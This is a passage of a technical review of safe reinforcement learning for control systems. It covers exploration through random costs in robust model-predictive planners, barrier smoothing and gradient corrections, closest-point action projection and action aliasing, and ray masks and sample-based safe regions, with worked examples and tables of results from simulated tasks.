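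Gros and Zanon illustrate the same effect for two-dimensional actions that must lie in a disc. When the planner's own action is on the edge of the disc, the explored actions are no longer centred on it, because they can move only inwards or along the edge. When the planner's objective pushes the action hard against the edge, the spread of the explored actions collapses.

With more dimensions, a larger share of the draws lands on the boundary. For example, suppose ten independent motors each have a safe range that covers the middle half of the full range, and q is drawn uniformly from the full ranges. The distance version moves every unsafe component to the nearest end of its safe range, so on average five of the ten components end up at a limit, and only 1 draw in 1,024 lies strictly inside the safe set. Resampling would accept draws at the same rate, but it would discard the other 1,023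 instead of moving them to the boundary.

If the safe set is a polytope, the linear term alone leads to a corner, apart from rare ties, and sharp corners come up most often. For a triangle with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, a push in a uniformly random direction leads to these corners in about 42, 33 and 25 per cent of draws. These probabilities follow from the shape of the safe set, which the designer doesn't know.

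Choosing a better distribution for q does not solve the problem in general. The distance version with a strong weight leaves every safe q unchanged, so drawing q uniformly from the safe set would make the actions uniform. But this requires a way to sample uniformly from the safe set, which would make the planner unnecessary.

### Smoothing the boundary

On the boundary, many values of d lead to the same action, so the action has no ordinary density there. Gros and Zanon solve this with an interior-point method, which adds a barrier to the planning cost, as in their softmax policy. The barrier is −τ times the sum of the logarithms of the distances to the constraints. In the cart example with the linear term alone, q = 0.5 leads to the action −1 without a barrier, about −0.98 with τ = 0.01, and about −0.85 with τ = 0.1. The result still satisfies all the constraints but is slightly suboptimal,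 and the error grows with τ.

Under mild conditions, different values of d now always lead to different actions, so the density of an action is

π(a|s) = ϱ(d) / |det(∂a/∂d)|,

where d is the value that produced a, and ϱ is the density from which the program drew it. The denominator measures how much the planner stretches or squeezes a small region around d. In the example with the cost (a + 0.6)² and no barrier, an action inside the interval is −0.6 − d/2, so the planner squeezes every region to half its length, and the density of the action is twice the density of d. At an end of the interval the denominator is zero and the formula fails. A barrier keeps it above zero, but it is very small when τ is small, and the density then has a sharp peak just inside the boundary.

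The program gets the derivatives by solving systems of linear equations at the planner's solution. It needs no further sampling, even for the score, though the work for the score grows with the number of parameters the agent learns. A planner with a random cost can therefore provide the draw, density and score that learning methods may require. However, the designer can calculate the density but can't choose it. Zanon and Gros also warn that exploring under constraints can bias policy gradients.

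### What the simulations tested

Zanon and Gros tested their learning scheme in two simulations. The first used a linear system with two states, each limited to between −1 and 1, and a planning horizon of 20 steps. The disturbances came from a regular octagon, which the planner approximated with a four-sided polygon. Over 200 steps, the agent adjusted the polygon by Q-learning while the target for one of the states moved from −1 to 1 and back. The polygon was much simpler than the convex hull of the observed disturbances, the smallest convex region containing all of them, which had 28 sides.

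The shape of the polygon mattered because the targets lay exactly on the constraints, and the margin determined how close the system could get to them. At step 34, the tightened constraint near the target of 1 became active, and the agent began to fit the polygon more closely on the side relevant to that constraint. This eventually reduced the margin by about 0.019. Zanon and Gros ran this simulation without exploration, so it tested the planner and how its parameters were learned, but not the random cost.

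Zanon and Gros's second simulation was of an industrial evaporator, in which the agent controls a pressure and a flow to keep a concentration and another pressure within limits. The planner used a linear approximation of this nonlinear process. Q-learning ran for 10,000 samples, and the parameters had stopped changing by the end. This time the polygon grew, because a larger one fitted an important corner of the disturbances better. The larger polygon and a new correction K moved the terminal set towards the target. Zanon and Gros do not report whether any of the 10,000 actions came from a random cost, so the run is not evidence that this technique works.

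They report that computing the margins took about twice as long as solving the planning problem in their partly optimised Matlab code. An exploring agent does not have to recompute them for every draw, since the margins change only when learning changes the parameters.

Gros and Zanon used random costs in the simulations of their two-part paper. The system had two actions and two states, and the states had to stay within a circle of radius 1. The planner looked ten steps ahead, and the agent updated its parameters after every 30 runs of 20 steps each. Its performance improved without endangering safety on both a stable and an unstable system, although the unstable one needed smaller updates.

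The exploration in these simulations was slight, however. Each component of d had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the planner's cost was so strongly curved that a disturbance of this size moved the action by at most about 0.003. The results support using small random costs to explore close to the planner's own action, but the simulations did not test whether larger random costs can explore a whole safe set.

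### Safe actions that the agent never tries

The planner cannot choose an action that its constraints exclude, whatever the value of q. If −0.41 were the best action when the pole's lean is 0.5, the three-step planner would never try it, so the agent could never learn from experience that it was best.

A short planning horizon is one source of this loss. At the same lean, the exact limit is −0.4, but a one-step plan allows actions only up to −0.533, a two-step plan up to −0.467 and a four-step plan up to −0.417. The choice of K can cause a far greater loss. With K = 1.2 instead of 1.5, the gap could grow towards 1, and correcting it would take an action of nearly 1.2, beyond the motor's range. No terminal set exists for this K, so the planner would reject every action in every state, even when upright.

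Simplified disturbance sets also rule out some safe actions. The smallest square around a regular octagon has about 21 per cent more area than the octagon, so a planner that uses the square guards against gusts in its corners that never occur. Treating nonlinear motion as a disturbance also enlarges W. In the swerve example, choosing one side of the obstacle in advance excludes half of the safe actions.

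Zanon and Gros reduce the loss by letting the agent learn both K and the shape of W. The agent adjusts them to perform better at its current task, so it tends to recover the actions that matter for that task. It may accept a larger W if that set fits better where the task comes close to a constraint. Actions that would matter only for a different task can remain unavailable.

In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) simulated a motor balancing a pendulum upright, using a planner that looks one step ahead. Instead of a random term, they added a bonus for actions whose results their learned model predicted with the least certainty. A barrier kept the pendulum inside a region that they had checked by sampling. They gave the bonus no more weight than the barrier so that exploration could not outweigh safety.

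In one run of 50,000 steps, this planner covered about 67 per cent of the area that a cruder strategy reached in 50 runs of 1,000 steps. The cruder strategy applied full torque in a random direction and switched to a safe controller near the edge of the region, with no formal guarantee of staying inside. It also had 50 starts instead of one, so the planner's caution may not explain all of the difference.

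Planners can also handle safe sets that are not convex if they sample whole plans instead of solving the planning problem exactly. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) combines this kind of planning with reinforcement learning for simulated robots. The program draws a batch of random plans near the previous solution and simulates each one with learned models. If a plan fails the safety test at some step, the program replaces the plan's actions up to that step with the beginning of a randomly chosen safe plan, and keeps the remaining actions so that the plans stay varied.

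Many planners of this type finish by averaging the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. Kaypak and colleagues use the average only to decide where to draw a second batch, because the average of two safe plans may be unsafe, as with the two swerves. The program runs the same safety checks on the second batch and picks the passing plan with the highest predicted reward. If no plan in a batch passes, the program starts again, and after five failures it ignores the reward and looks for the plan with the best safety margin.

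This planner gives a weaker guarantee than a tube does. Its safety test uses a learned function h that should be negative in unsafe states. The expected value of h after one step must be at least a fixed fraction of its present value (0.95 in the experiments). Under further conditions on the accuracy of the models, this limits the probability of leaving the safe region within a finite number of steps. Computing the expected value exactly would take too long, so the program evaluates h at the average predicted state and subtracts an allowance for the spread of the predictions. The test therefore rejects some actions that meet the requirement. For example, if h is 0.4 now, its expected value must be at least 0.38, but with an allowance of 0.01, h must be at least 0.39 at the average predicted state.

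Replacing unsafe beginnings also reduces the variety of first actions. If only 5 plans in a batch of 100 begin with a safe action, the other 95 copy their first actions from those 5, so the program has only five first actions to choose from, however many safe ones exist.

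## How does exploring inside the safe set distort learning?

A planner with a random cost often returns actions on the boundary of the safe set, and so does any method that moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe one. These actions are safe, but the agent also has to learn from them. Most learning rules assume that exploration varies the action evenly around the policy's own choice, which is impossible when that choice is next to a constraint.

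Suppose the safe actions are those with a ≤ 0 and the policy chooses a = 0, at the limit. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and replaces every positive result with 0. Half of the explored actions then equal exactly 0. The mean of all explored actions shifts from 0 to about −0.40σ, and their variance falls from σ² to about 0.34σ².

### Misjudging the slope

The shift causes trouble for the deterministic policy gradient, a method for improving a policy that has no randomness of its own. It uses the formula

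∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇ₐA(s, a)] at a = π(s).

Here A is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much more an action costs than the policy's own choice. Its derivative ∇ₐA is the slope of the cost with respect to the action, and ∇π(s) is how the policy's action changes with its parameters. The policy's own action always has an advantage of zero, so the agent can learn the slope only by trying other actions. It subtracts an estimate V̂ of V from the costs it observes and fits a straight line that passes through zero at the policy's action.

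Suppose the true slope at the limit is −2, so higher actions would have a lower cost if they were allowed, and V̂ is too high by 0.05. This error tilts the fitted line when the noise is on only one side of the policy's action, whereas with centred noise its effects on the two sides cancel. With one-sided noise, the fitted slope is about −1.6 for σ = 0.1 and about +2 for σ = 0.01. The positive slope would lead the agent away from the limit, even though the best allowed action is there. Reducing the noise makes the estimate worse because the same error is spread over a shorter distance.

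The smaller variance causes a different error. For example, a parameter θ might raise the action equally in two equally common states. The slope is +1 in the first state, where the noise is unrestricted, and −2 in the second, where a constraint reduces the variance of the explored actions to 0.34σ². The average slope is −0.5, so the agent should raise θ. But if it fits one line to the data from both states, the second state counts about a third as much as the first because its actions varied less. The fitted slope is then about +0.24, and the agent lowers θ.

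### Correcting the mean and the variance

In the second part of their two-part paper, Gros and Zanon correct both errors by changing the line that the agent fits. They estimate the advantage as

Â(s, a) = wᵀ ∇π(s) M (a − π(s) − c),

where the agent fits the weights w. The standard method sets the offset c to zero and the matrix M to the identity, which means leaving both out. Gros and Zanon instead let c follow the mean η of the exploration a − π(s), and let M follow the inverse of its covariance Σ, which records how much the action varies in each direction. If σ² is the scale of the noise variance, they require that

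(η − c)/σ² → 0 and MΣ/σ² → I as σ → 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Under these conditions, they prove that the estimated gradient approaches the true one as the noise shrinks. In the first example, c = −0.40σ restores the slope of −2 at both noise levels. In the second, dividing by the variance in each state restores the average of −0.5.

The proof expands Q around the policy's action and tracks three sources of error. The curvature of Q contributes less as the noise shrinks, the condition on c removes the effect of errors in V̂, and the condition on M weights each state correctly. The proof also assumes that Q is smooth almost everywhere and that a small change in the policy changes the system's behaviour only slightly. These assumptions are less unusual than the two limits. Gros and Zanon remark that reinforcement learning typically needs such assumptions, though they often go unstated.

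The agent still has to find c and M in every state. Estimating them by drawing many random costs and solving the planning problem for each would take far too long. A Taylor expansion, which approximates the planner's response to noise by its first and second derivatives, is much faster, but it requires a smooth response. With hard constraints, the response has a kink wherever an action reaches a limit.

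### Smoothing the planner's response

The barrier from the previous section removes the kink. Take a planner that would like to choose a = θ, must keep a ≤ 0, and receives a random push d:

minimise ½(a − θ)² + d·a − τ log(−a).

Its solution is

a = ½(x − √(x² + 4τ)), with x = θ − d.

Without the barrier, the action would follow x up to 0 and then stay there. The barrier makes the action bend gradually towards 0 without reaching it, so different pushes always give different actions. In the first part of their paper, Gros and Zanon prove this property for general planners, at least for small changes in d. The barrier turns every constraint into part of the cost, so no constraint can fix the action at one value. Only the model's equations remain, and they determine the later states without restricting the first action. The proof requires that the constraints active at the solution are independent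 of one another and that the cost curves upwards in the directions the plan can still move.

In this example, c is half the noise variance times the second derivative of the action with respect to d, and M is one divided by the square of the first derivative. With several motors, matrices of derivatives replace these single derivatives. For θ = 0 and τ = 0.01, the policy's action is −0.1, a small push changes the action by half the size of the push, and the mean action shifts by −1.25σ². Gros and Zanon used this τ and a noise variance of 0.001 in their simulations. With these values, the shift is −0.00125 and the standard deviation of the action is about 0.016, so the exploration is nearly centred on the policy's action.

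Smoothing stops the error from blowing up as the noise shrinks, but removing the bias also requires the offset c. If V̂ is again 0.05 too high and the agent leaves out c, the fitted slope is −1.75 instead of −2, however small the noise.

### When the smoothing vanishes

A smaller τ lets the planner get closer to the true optimum, so a designer might want to make it tiny. If the planner pushes against the limit, this almost stops exploration. For θ = 1 the example gives:

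| τ | Action | Share of a small push that reaches the action | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.092 | 7.7% | 167 |
| 0.01 | −0.0099 | 0.97% | 10,600 |
| 0.001 | −0.0010 | 0.10% | 1,006,000 |

M grows about 63-fold over the first tenfold cut in τ and about 95-fold over the second, because it inverts a squeeze that gets stronger as τ shrinks. At τ = 0 the action does not respond to small pushes, so M does not exist. A program can use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the directions that still respond, but Gros and Zanon call the resulting definition somewhat arbitrary, and it no longer varies smoothly.

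The Taylor expansion also fails if τ is too small for the noise. For θ = 0, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a noise variance of 0.001, the formula for c gives −0.125, ten times the actual shift of about −0.012. Reducing τ may therefore require reducing the noise too, which leaves the agent with even smaller differences in cost to learn from.

Whether the lost exploration harms learning depends on what the agent is learning. If the agent adjusts only the planner's cost, here through θ, the missing exploration does no harm in the limit. Changing θ, like exploring, cannot move the action past the constraint, so the agent needs no information about what happens in that direction. Gros and Zanon prove that the gradient estimate stays correct in this case.

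If the agent also learns the limit, the constraint becomes a ≤ b. Raising b by 0.1 moves the action by almost 0.1, in the direction that the noise no longer explores. The agent has no data on whether such a move would help, so its gradient can be wrong. In an example from Gros and Zanon, where actions are confined to a disc, the gradient is right for the two parameters that set the desired action but wrong for the one that sets the size of the disc.

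Robust planners often have to learn parameters that move the limits, such as the disturbance set W and the correction K. In their simulations, Gros and Zanon let the agent adjust both, along with the planner's model and targets, and kept τ at 0.01. They recommend a positive τ whenever learning changes the model or the constraints. They had shown earlier that adjusting only the cost function is enough in theory, but it may then need many more parameters than a designer would like.

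Gros and Zanon used the corrections throughout their simulations, so the results do not show how much the corrections matter in practice. Gros and Zanon write that the error from leaving them out has yet to be studied in detail.

### Moving the best action to the nearest safe one

Many designers don't put the policy inside a planner. They let a neural network propose an action and add a filter that executes the nearest safe one:

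minimise ½‖a − π(s)‖² subject to a ∈ A(s).

This method, closest-point projection, needs only one optimisation per action, and a robust planner can supply the constraints. Gros and colleagues (2020) studied whether an agent can still learn the best safe policy with such a filter, and the answer depends on the learning method.

In Q-learning the agent estimates Q and picks the action that minimises it. Suppose that in some state

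Q = (a₁ − 1)² + 1.6(a₁ − 1)a₂ + a₂²,

and that only actions with a₁ ≤ 0 are safe. The cheapest action overall is (1, 0), at cost 0. The filter replaces it with (0, 0), which costs 1. But (0, 0.8) is also safe and costs only 0.36. Lowering a₁ to 0 makes a higher a₂ worthwhile, because the middle term links the two components. The filter ignores this link, since it measures the distance between actions and not the difference in their costs. Without the middle term, (0, 0) would be the best safe action and the filter would find it. With a single motor, an interval of safe actions and a convex Q, the nearest safe action is always the best one.

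Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the safe actions. If the agent's estimate of Q is correct for all safe actions, this gives the best safe policy. A better one would have to choose, in some state, a safe action with a lower Q, but the minimisation already selects the safe action with the lowest Q.

Restricting the minimisation to safe actions also prevents errors in Q for unsafe actions from determining the agent's choice. An agent that only takes safe actions has no data on unsafe ones, so its estimate of Q can be arbitrarily wrong for them. Without the restriction, the minimum may lie outside the safe set merely because of such an error, and the filter would then execute the safe action nearest to that false minimum.

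The restriction must also apply during learning. Q-learning updates the value of an action using the lowest Q in the next state. In the example state, an unrestricted minimum gives 0, although every safe action has a Q of at least 0.36. The agent would then underestimate the cost of every action that leads there. SARSA, a variant that uses the Q of the action the agent actually takes next, needs no separate restriction in its update if the agent always picks safe actions.

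### Policy gradients behind a filter

The deterministic policy gradient multiplies the slope of the cost by the rate at which the policy's action changes. When a filter modifies the action before it is executed, the gradient should instead use the rate at which the executed action changes. Gros and colleagues show that this rate can be calculated by multiplying ∇π by a matrix P (which they call M). If the safe set is a polytope, P keeps the part of a movement that runs along the active constraints and removes the part that pushes against them.

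Leaving out P can reverse the gradient. In the same example, let one parameter θ control both components, so that the policy proposes (1 + θ, −θ). For θ near 0, the filter executes (0, −θ), which costs 1 + 1.6θ + θ². The agent should lower θ to −0.8, which gives the best safe action. An agent that ignores the filter multiplies the slopes of Q at (0, 0), −2 and −1.6, by the rates at which the proposed components change with θ, 1 and −1. The products add up to −0.4, so the agent raises θ. It continues until θ = 1, where the executed action costs 3.6, ten times as much as the best one.

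On a curved boundary, P also changes the length of a movement. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the policy proposes an action 4 units from the centre, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the executed action only a quarter as far. In a corner where the constraints block every direction, P is zero, so that state contributes nothing to the gradient.

With a random policy, as with random costs, the executed actions have no ordinary density on the boundary of the safe set, so they have no score there. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still unbiased if the agent uses the score of the original policy, evaluated at the action it drew before filtering, together with the advantage of the action it executed.

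For example, suppose the safe actions are again a ≤ 0, the policy draws from a normal distribution centred on θ = 0, and an action a has cost −a. Raising θ slightly raises the executed action only when the draw is below the limit, which happens half the time, so the expected cost changes at a rate of −0.5. The gradient estimate averages −0.5 if the score is evaluated at the original draws, but about −0.34 if it is evaluated at the executed actions, because every draw above the limit then has a score of zero.

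The correction is this simple because the filter doesn't depend on θ, so the agent's parameters have no further influence once it has drawn an action. In a planner with a random cost, the parameters are part of the optimisation and affect how each draw turns into an action, so the score needs the extra derivatives from the smoothed planner. The same difficulty arises if the filter is a planner whose cost depends on θ.

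Gros and colleagues simulated only the random case, with two states, two actions and a ten-step robust planner as the filter. They report the corrected method's performance during training, but no run without the correction.

### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Markgraf, Sawant, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, examined a choice that every designer of such a filter faces. They studied actor-critic methods, in which the agent learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of Q or V (the critic).

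One option is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent records the action it proposed and the cost or reward that followed, and the learning algorithm is unchanged. The critic then estimates the value of proposed actions, including unsafe ones. The other option is to treat the filter as part of the policy. The critic then estimates the value of executed actions, and the program computes the policy gradient through the filter, which requires the matrix P.

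Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. A given proposal leads to the same executed action in both cases, and every safe action is available because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged.

For some random policies, even the learning process is the same whether the agent records the proposal or the executed action. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, uses a critic that estimates only V, the value of a state, which doesn't depend on which action is recorded. Both versions also evaluate the score at the proposal, so they make the same updates if they start with the same parameters and random numbers.

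Deterministic policies behave differently because many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose that a ≤ 0 is safe, that an action's penalty is (a + 0.5)², and that the policy proposes a = 1. The filter executes 0, which has a penalty of 0.25. It would also execute 0 if the policy proposed 0.9 or 1.1, so small changes to the proposal don't change the penalty, and the gradient is zero. The policy keeps proposing 1, although −0.5 is safe and has no penalty.

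A small change really does have no effect here, so this zero is not a bias. The agent is on a plateau and would have to make a large change to get off it. A random policy is more likely to do so. If it drew actions around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 per cent would be below 0, and the agent would find out that these are better. Ray masks avoid merging the proposals, because they move each action along a line towards the middle of the safe set.

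The plateau affects the two options differently. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. But a neural network critic trained on limited data is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors may leave a slope that helps the policy back towards the safe set. With the filter in the policy, the program multiplies by P, which always removes this direction exactly. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy.

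### Giving the plateau a slope

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues used a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action, where w is a weight. Since the critic also includes future penalties, the agent learns to avoid situations in which the filter would have to intervene later. But the agent then no longer optimises its original task, and if w is too large, it may give up good actions near the boundary of the safe set.

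Such a penalty in the reward does not help if the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient still passes through P. Other researchers had therefore added the squared distance directly to the policy's loss, bypassing the filter. This pulls unsafe proposals back to the boundary, but no further, and it does not account for future interventions.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalty for a proposed action. They train the policy using the ordinary critic's estimate for the filtered action and the penalty critic's estimate for the proposed action. This gives the agent the same objective as adding the penalty to the environment's reward. In a quadrotor illustration, the penalty critic led the policy into the interior of the safe set, while the direct distance term left it on the boundary.

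### Results on four tasks

They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point between three obstacles, and running a battery and a heat pump in a building. Each task has at most two action components. In all but the obstacle task, the filter checked that every possible next state lay in a safe zonotope. For the deterministic case, they used Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), with seven training runs per method.

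The table shows the average total reward after training with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the reward for the best of four penalty weights, from 0.1 to 2.

| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Obstacles | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| … with a penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
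| … with a distance term | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| … with a penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the environment worked better than placing it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, as the theory had suggested they might. With the better of its two remedies, the policy version was at least as good as the penalised environment version on all four tasks in statistical tests.

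The results varied widely between runs. In the obstacle task, the standard deviations were mostly around 20, larger than most of the differences between methods. Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results also favours the methods with a remedy, since the plain ones had only one try. The paper lists identical building results for the distance term under TD3 and A2C, so one set is probably a copying error.

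The remedies were sensitive to the penalty weight. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 in the environment reduced the number of interventions per test run from 194 to 46 and improved the reward. On the pendulum, the same weight stopped the interventions completely, but the reward fell from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs close to danger, that weight made the TD3 agent perform worse and led to more interventions.

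With A2C, the two placements gave the same results, as predicted. The plain version did very badly on the pendulum, with a reward of −177. The best penalty raised this to −25, and adding the distance term for the policy's mean raised it to −7. Among the obstacles, the plain version scored −19, and every remedy lowered the score. No remedy was best for every task and algorithm.

Training also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment, because the program had to differentiate through the optimisation at every update. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software to narrow this gap.

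### Where the analyses disagree

These results are compatible with the earlier paper because the two papers use different critics. Gros and colleagues warned that a deterministic gradient without P is biased, and Markgraf and colleagues found that a learning algorithm without P often does better. The biased formula combines the critic's slope at the executed action with the rate at which the proposal changes. An agent that treats the filter as part of its environment uses the critic's slope at the proposal, and an accurate critic of this kind already accounts for the filter. In the example with (1 + θ, −θ), such a critic is flat in the first component and has a slope of −1.6 in the second, which gives the correct gradient of +1.6. The warning still applies to a program that mixes the two kinds of critic.

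The practical advice differs. Gros and colleagues recommended computing P so that the gradient would be unbiased. Markgraf and colleagues show that an unbiased gradient can still leave the policy stuck on a plateau, and they consider the plain filter in the environment a strong starting point. They recommend differentiating through the filter only with a remedy for the plateau, and only if the performance gain justifies the extra computation.

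Gros and Zanon's corrections c and M address a situation that Markgraf and colleagues' experiments do not cover. Gros and Zanon fit a straight line to the advantage after subtracting V̂, so an error in V̂ can tilt the line when exploration is off-centre. Markgraf and colleagues use TD3, which trains a network to estimate Q directly, without subtracting V̂. Gros and Zanon also let learning change the constraints, in which case the missing direction can make the gradient wrong. Markgraf and colleagues keep the safe set fixed while the policy learns, so a zero gradient in that direction is correct.

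Their experiments also don't test filtering the best action in Q-learning, where the loss comes from ignoring Q when choosing among the safe actions. They leave out PPO and SAC because both modify the basic policy gradient and would need a separate analysis. For both placements they assume a convex safe set, since otherwise the nearest safe action may not be unique. In the swerve example, a proposal to drive straight on is equally close to −0.5 and 0.5, so a tiny change in the proposal would make the vehicle pass the obstacle on the other side.

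## Do simpler descriptions of the set make sampling practical?

A filter that executes the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal turns many proposals into the same action. Several groups have tried to avoid this by letting the agent sample from something as convenient as a box. Some replace the safe set with a simpler shape, and others stretch or shrink a box to fit the set.

The simplest replacement is the largest box that fits inside the safe set. In the tyre example, where braking and steering may total at most 1.2, this box limits each control to between 0 and 0.6. The agent can then draw the two values independently, but it can never brake fully, and it loses 47 per cent of the safe actions. The loss grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For the machine whose n joints share a battery, so that |a₁| + … + |aₙ| ≤ 1, the largest box lets each joint move by up to 1/n and fills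 n!/nⁿ of the safe set, which is 22 per cent for three joints and 0.04 per cent for ten.

### Computing the safe states in advance

Choosing an action is much easier once a program has computed S, the safe state set, because an action is then safe if every possible next state lies in S. For a car that follows another, Li and colleagues approximate S before training. Every half second, the agent chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. The disturbance is the acceleration of the car in front, which they limit to between −1.5 and 1.5 metres per second squared, based on a standard city driving cycle. The gap must be the distance covered in 1 to 2 seconds at the current speed, with speeds below 5 metres per second counted as 5.

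A program called the robust action governor replaces each unsafe acceleration with the nearest safe one in about 30 milliseconds. In 20 experiments, the governed agent never broke the rule during training, even though its initial policy aimed for a gap of 2.5 seconds. An agent without the governor broke the rule often at first and occasionally even after training. The governed agent also learned faster, because its gap stayed within the limits and its reward varied less.

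Li and colleagues stopped the recursion for S after ten passes, which cover five seconds of driving, so S may still contain states that are unsafe in the long run.

The agent explored by drawing accelerations from a grid over the full range. The governor moved unsafe draws to the edge of the safe range, so they clustered there. Because there was only one motor and S was defined by a list of inequalities, the program could have calculated the safe accelerations and drawn from them directly.

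Stolz and colleagues also start from a safe state set, for a simulated quadrotor, and convert it into inequalities on the action. For a direction ℓ, they require

ℓᵀ(As + Ba) ≤ ρ_S(ℓ) − ρ_W(ℓ),

where As + Ba is the predicted next state and ρ measures how far a set extends in the direction ℓ. The last term leaves room for the worst disturbance. Their S and W are zonotopes, and they check the directions of the line segments that make up the two sets. To keep the next state inside S, however, a program has to check the directions perpendicular to the faces of S, and the segments generally point elsewhere. Unless the segments of S meet at right angles, these inequalities can admit actions that leave the set. Checking every face would close the gap, but it can take far more inequalities.

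### Shrinking actions towards a safe centre

The ray mask, which Stolz and others proposed in 2024, moves actions towards a central point of the safe set. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in three steps:

1. Find a centre of the safe set and draw a ray from it through the proposed action.
2. Measure how far the safe set and the full range of actions extend along this ray.
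3. Move the action along the ray until it is the same fraction of the way to the safe edge as it was to the outer edge.

At distance 6 and speed 3, the cart has the safe set [−1, 0], centred at −0.5, within the full range [−1, 1]. The action 0.25 is halfway from the centre to the outer limit of 1, so the mask moves it to −0.25, halfway from the centre to the safe limit of 0. The mask also changes actions that were already safe, for example −0.2 to −0.4, but no two proposals lead to the same action.

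The agent can therefore draw from the box and still calculate the density of the action it executes. If the mask shrinks distances by a factor r in the direction of the draw, then in n dimensions

density of the executed action = density of the draw / rⁿ.

For the cart, r is 1/3 above the centre and 1 below it, so uniform draws from the full range land between −0.5 and 0 three times as often as between −1 and −0.5. The mask doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the executed action has the same score as the original draw. PPO can also compare densities before and after an update without knowing r, because rⁿ cancels in the ratio. But the entropy that SAC uses changes, because the mask squeezes some regions more than others.

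The safe set has to be star-shaped, meaning the straight line from the centre to any safe action stays inside the set. Every convex set is star-shaped. Walter and colleagues prove that the safe action set is convex if S is a zonotope, the model is linear in the action, and the disturbances form another zonotope.

A designer who specifies the safe actions directly as a zonotope already knows its centre. If the set is derived from S, the program has to look for a centre in every state. Walter and colleagues compared two methods. One grows a zonotope inside the safe set and uses its centre. The other finds the safe action nearest to the proposed one, extends the line between them to the far side of the set, and uses the midpoint of the part inside the set. This midpoint method takes less computation but works only for unsafe proposals and leaves safe ones unchanged, so the resulting map is discontinuous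 at the boundary. For the cart, the action 0 stays at 0, but an action slightly above 0 moves to about −0.33.

The jump seems to hurt learning. On a quadrotor task, the average return (higher is better) was −251 with the fitted zonotope and −432 with the midpoint. On an energy task, the returns were −8,793 and −79,594, respectively. Both methods reached −8 on a pendulum task. Walter and colleagues conclude that a smooth map appears to matter more than leaving safe actions unchanged.

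They also compared the ray mask with closest-point projection. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the filter kept the system inside a precomputed set in which it could stay forever. In the energy task, the agent ran a battery and a heat pump in a house. Besides PPO and SAC, they used SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates through the simulator instead of estimating the gradient from scores. The table shows the average return over ten runs, leaving out runs that never converged.

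| Algorithm and task | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC, pendulum | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| SHAC, quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| SHAC, energy | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| PPO, pendulum | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| PPO, quadrotor | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| PPO, energy | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| SAC, pendulum | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| SAC, quadrotor | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
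| SAC, energy | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |

The ray mask did better than projection in five of the nine cases, but with PPO it failed badly on the energy task. Walter and colleagues attribute this failure to the mask weakening the effect of changes in the proposed action. If the safe set is a tenth as wide as the full range, moving the proposed action by 0.1 along the ray moves the executed action by only 0.01.

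Ignoring this factor when computing the gradient still gives the right direction if the best action is safe, but otherwise it can lead the policy to the wrong point on the boundary. When this was tried, one or two runs in ten failed to converge on each task. A curved mask disturbs safe actions less (it moves −0.2 to −0.23 rather than to −0.4) and presses unsafe ones closer to the boundary. With an added penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions, the curved mask gave the best quadrotor result of all the ray masks, and every run converged.

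The mask takes a lot of computation when the program has to find the centre itself. On the pendulum, training took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long as it did without a safeguard, compared with 4.5 to 5.1 times as long for projection.

### Finding a safe region by testing samples

If standing still is always safe for a robot arm, there is no need to search for a centre. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's current position as the centre, so the mask shortens a movement without changing its direction.

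No formula is available for the set of collision-free joint positions, but a simulator can check whether any given position causes a collision. The program starts with the box of permitted joint changes, samples 1,024 positions in it and counts the collisions. If there are too many, it searches from the colliding positions back towards the arm's intended path, repeatedly halving the distance to find positions that are still free. It makes flat cuts through the region at those positions and samples again from the smaller region, up to twelve times in all. If too many samples still collide, the arm moves towards the middle of the region instead of following the policy.

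The aim is to find, with 99.5 per cent confidence, a polytope that is at most 2 per cent in collision. The theorem behind the test requires at least 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where ε = 0.02, δ = 0.005 and τ = 0.5 is a setting of the test. That is about 2,100 samples, twice as many as Beaudin and colleagues used. The guarantee also assumes that the executed action is drawn uniformly from the polytope, so a policy that repeatedly chose actions from the colliding 2 per cent could cause a collision every time.

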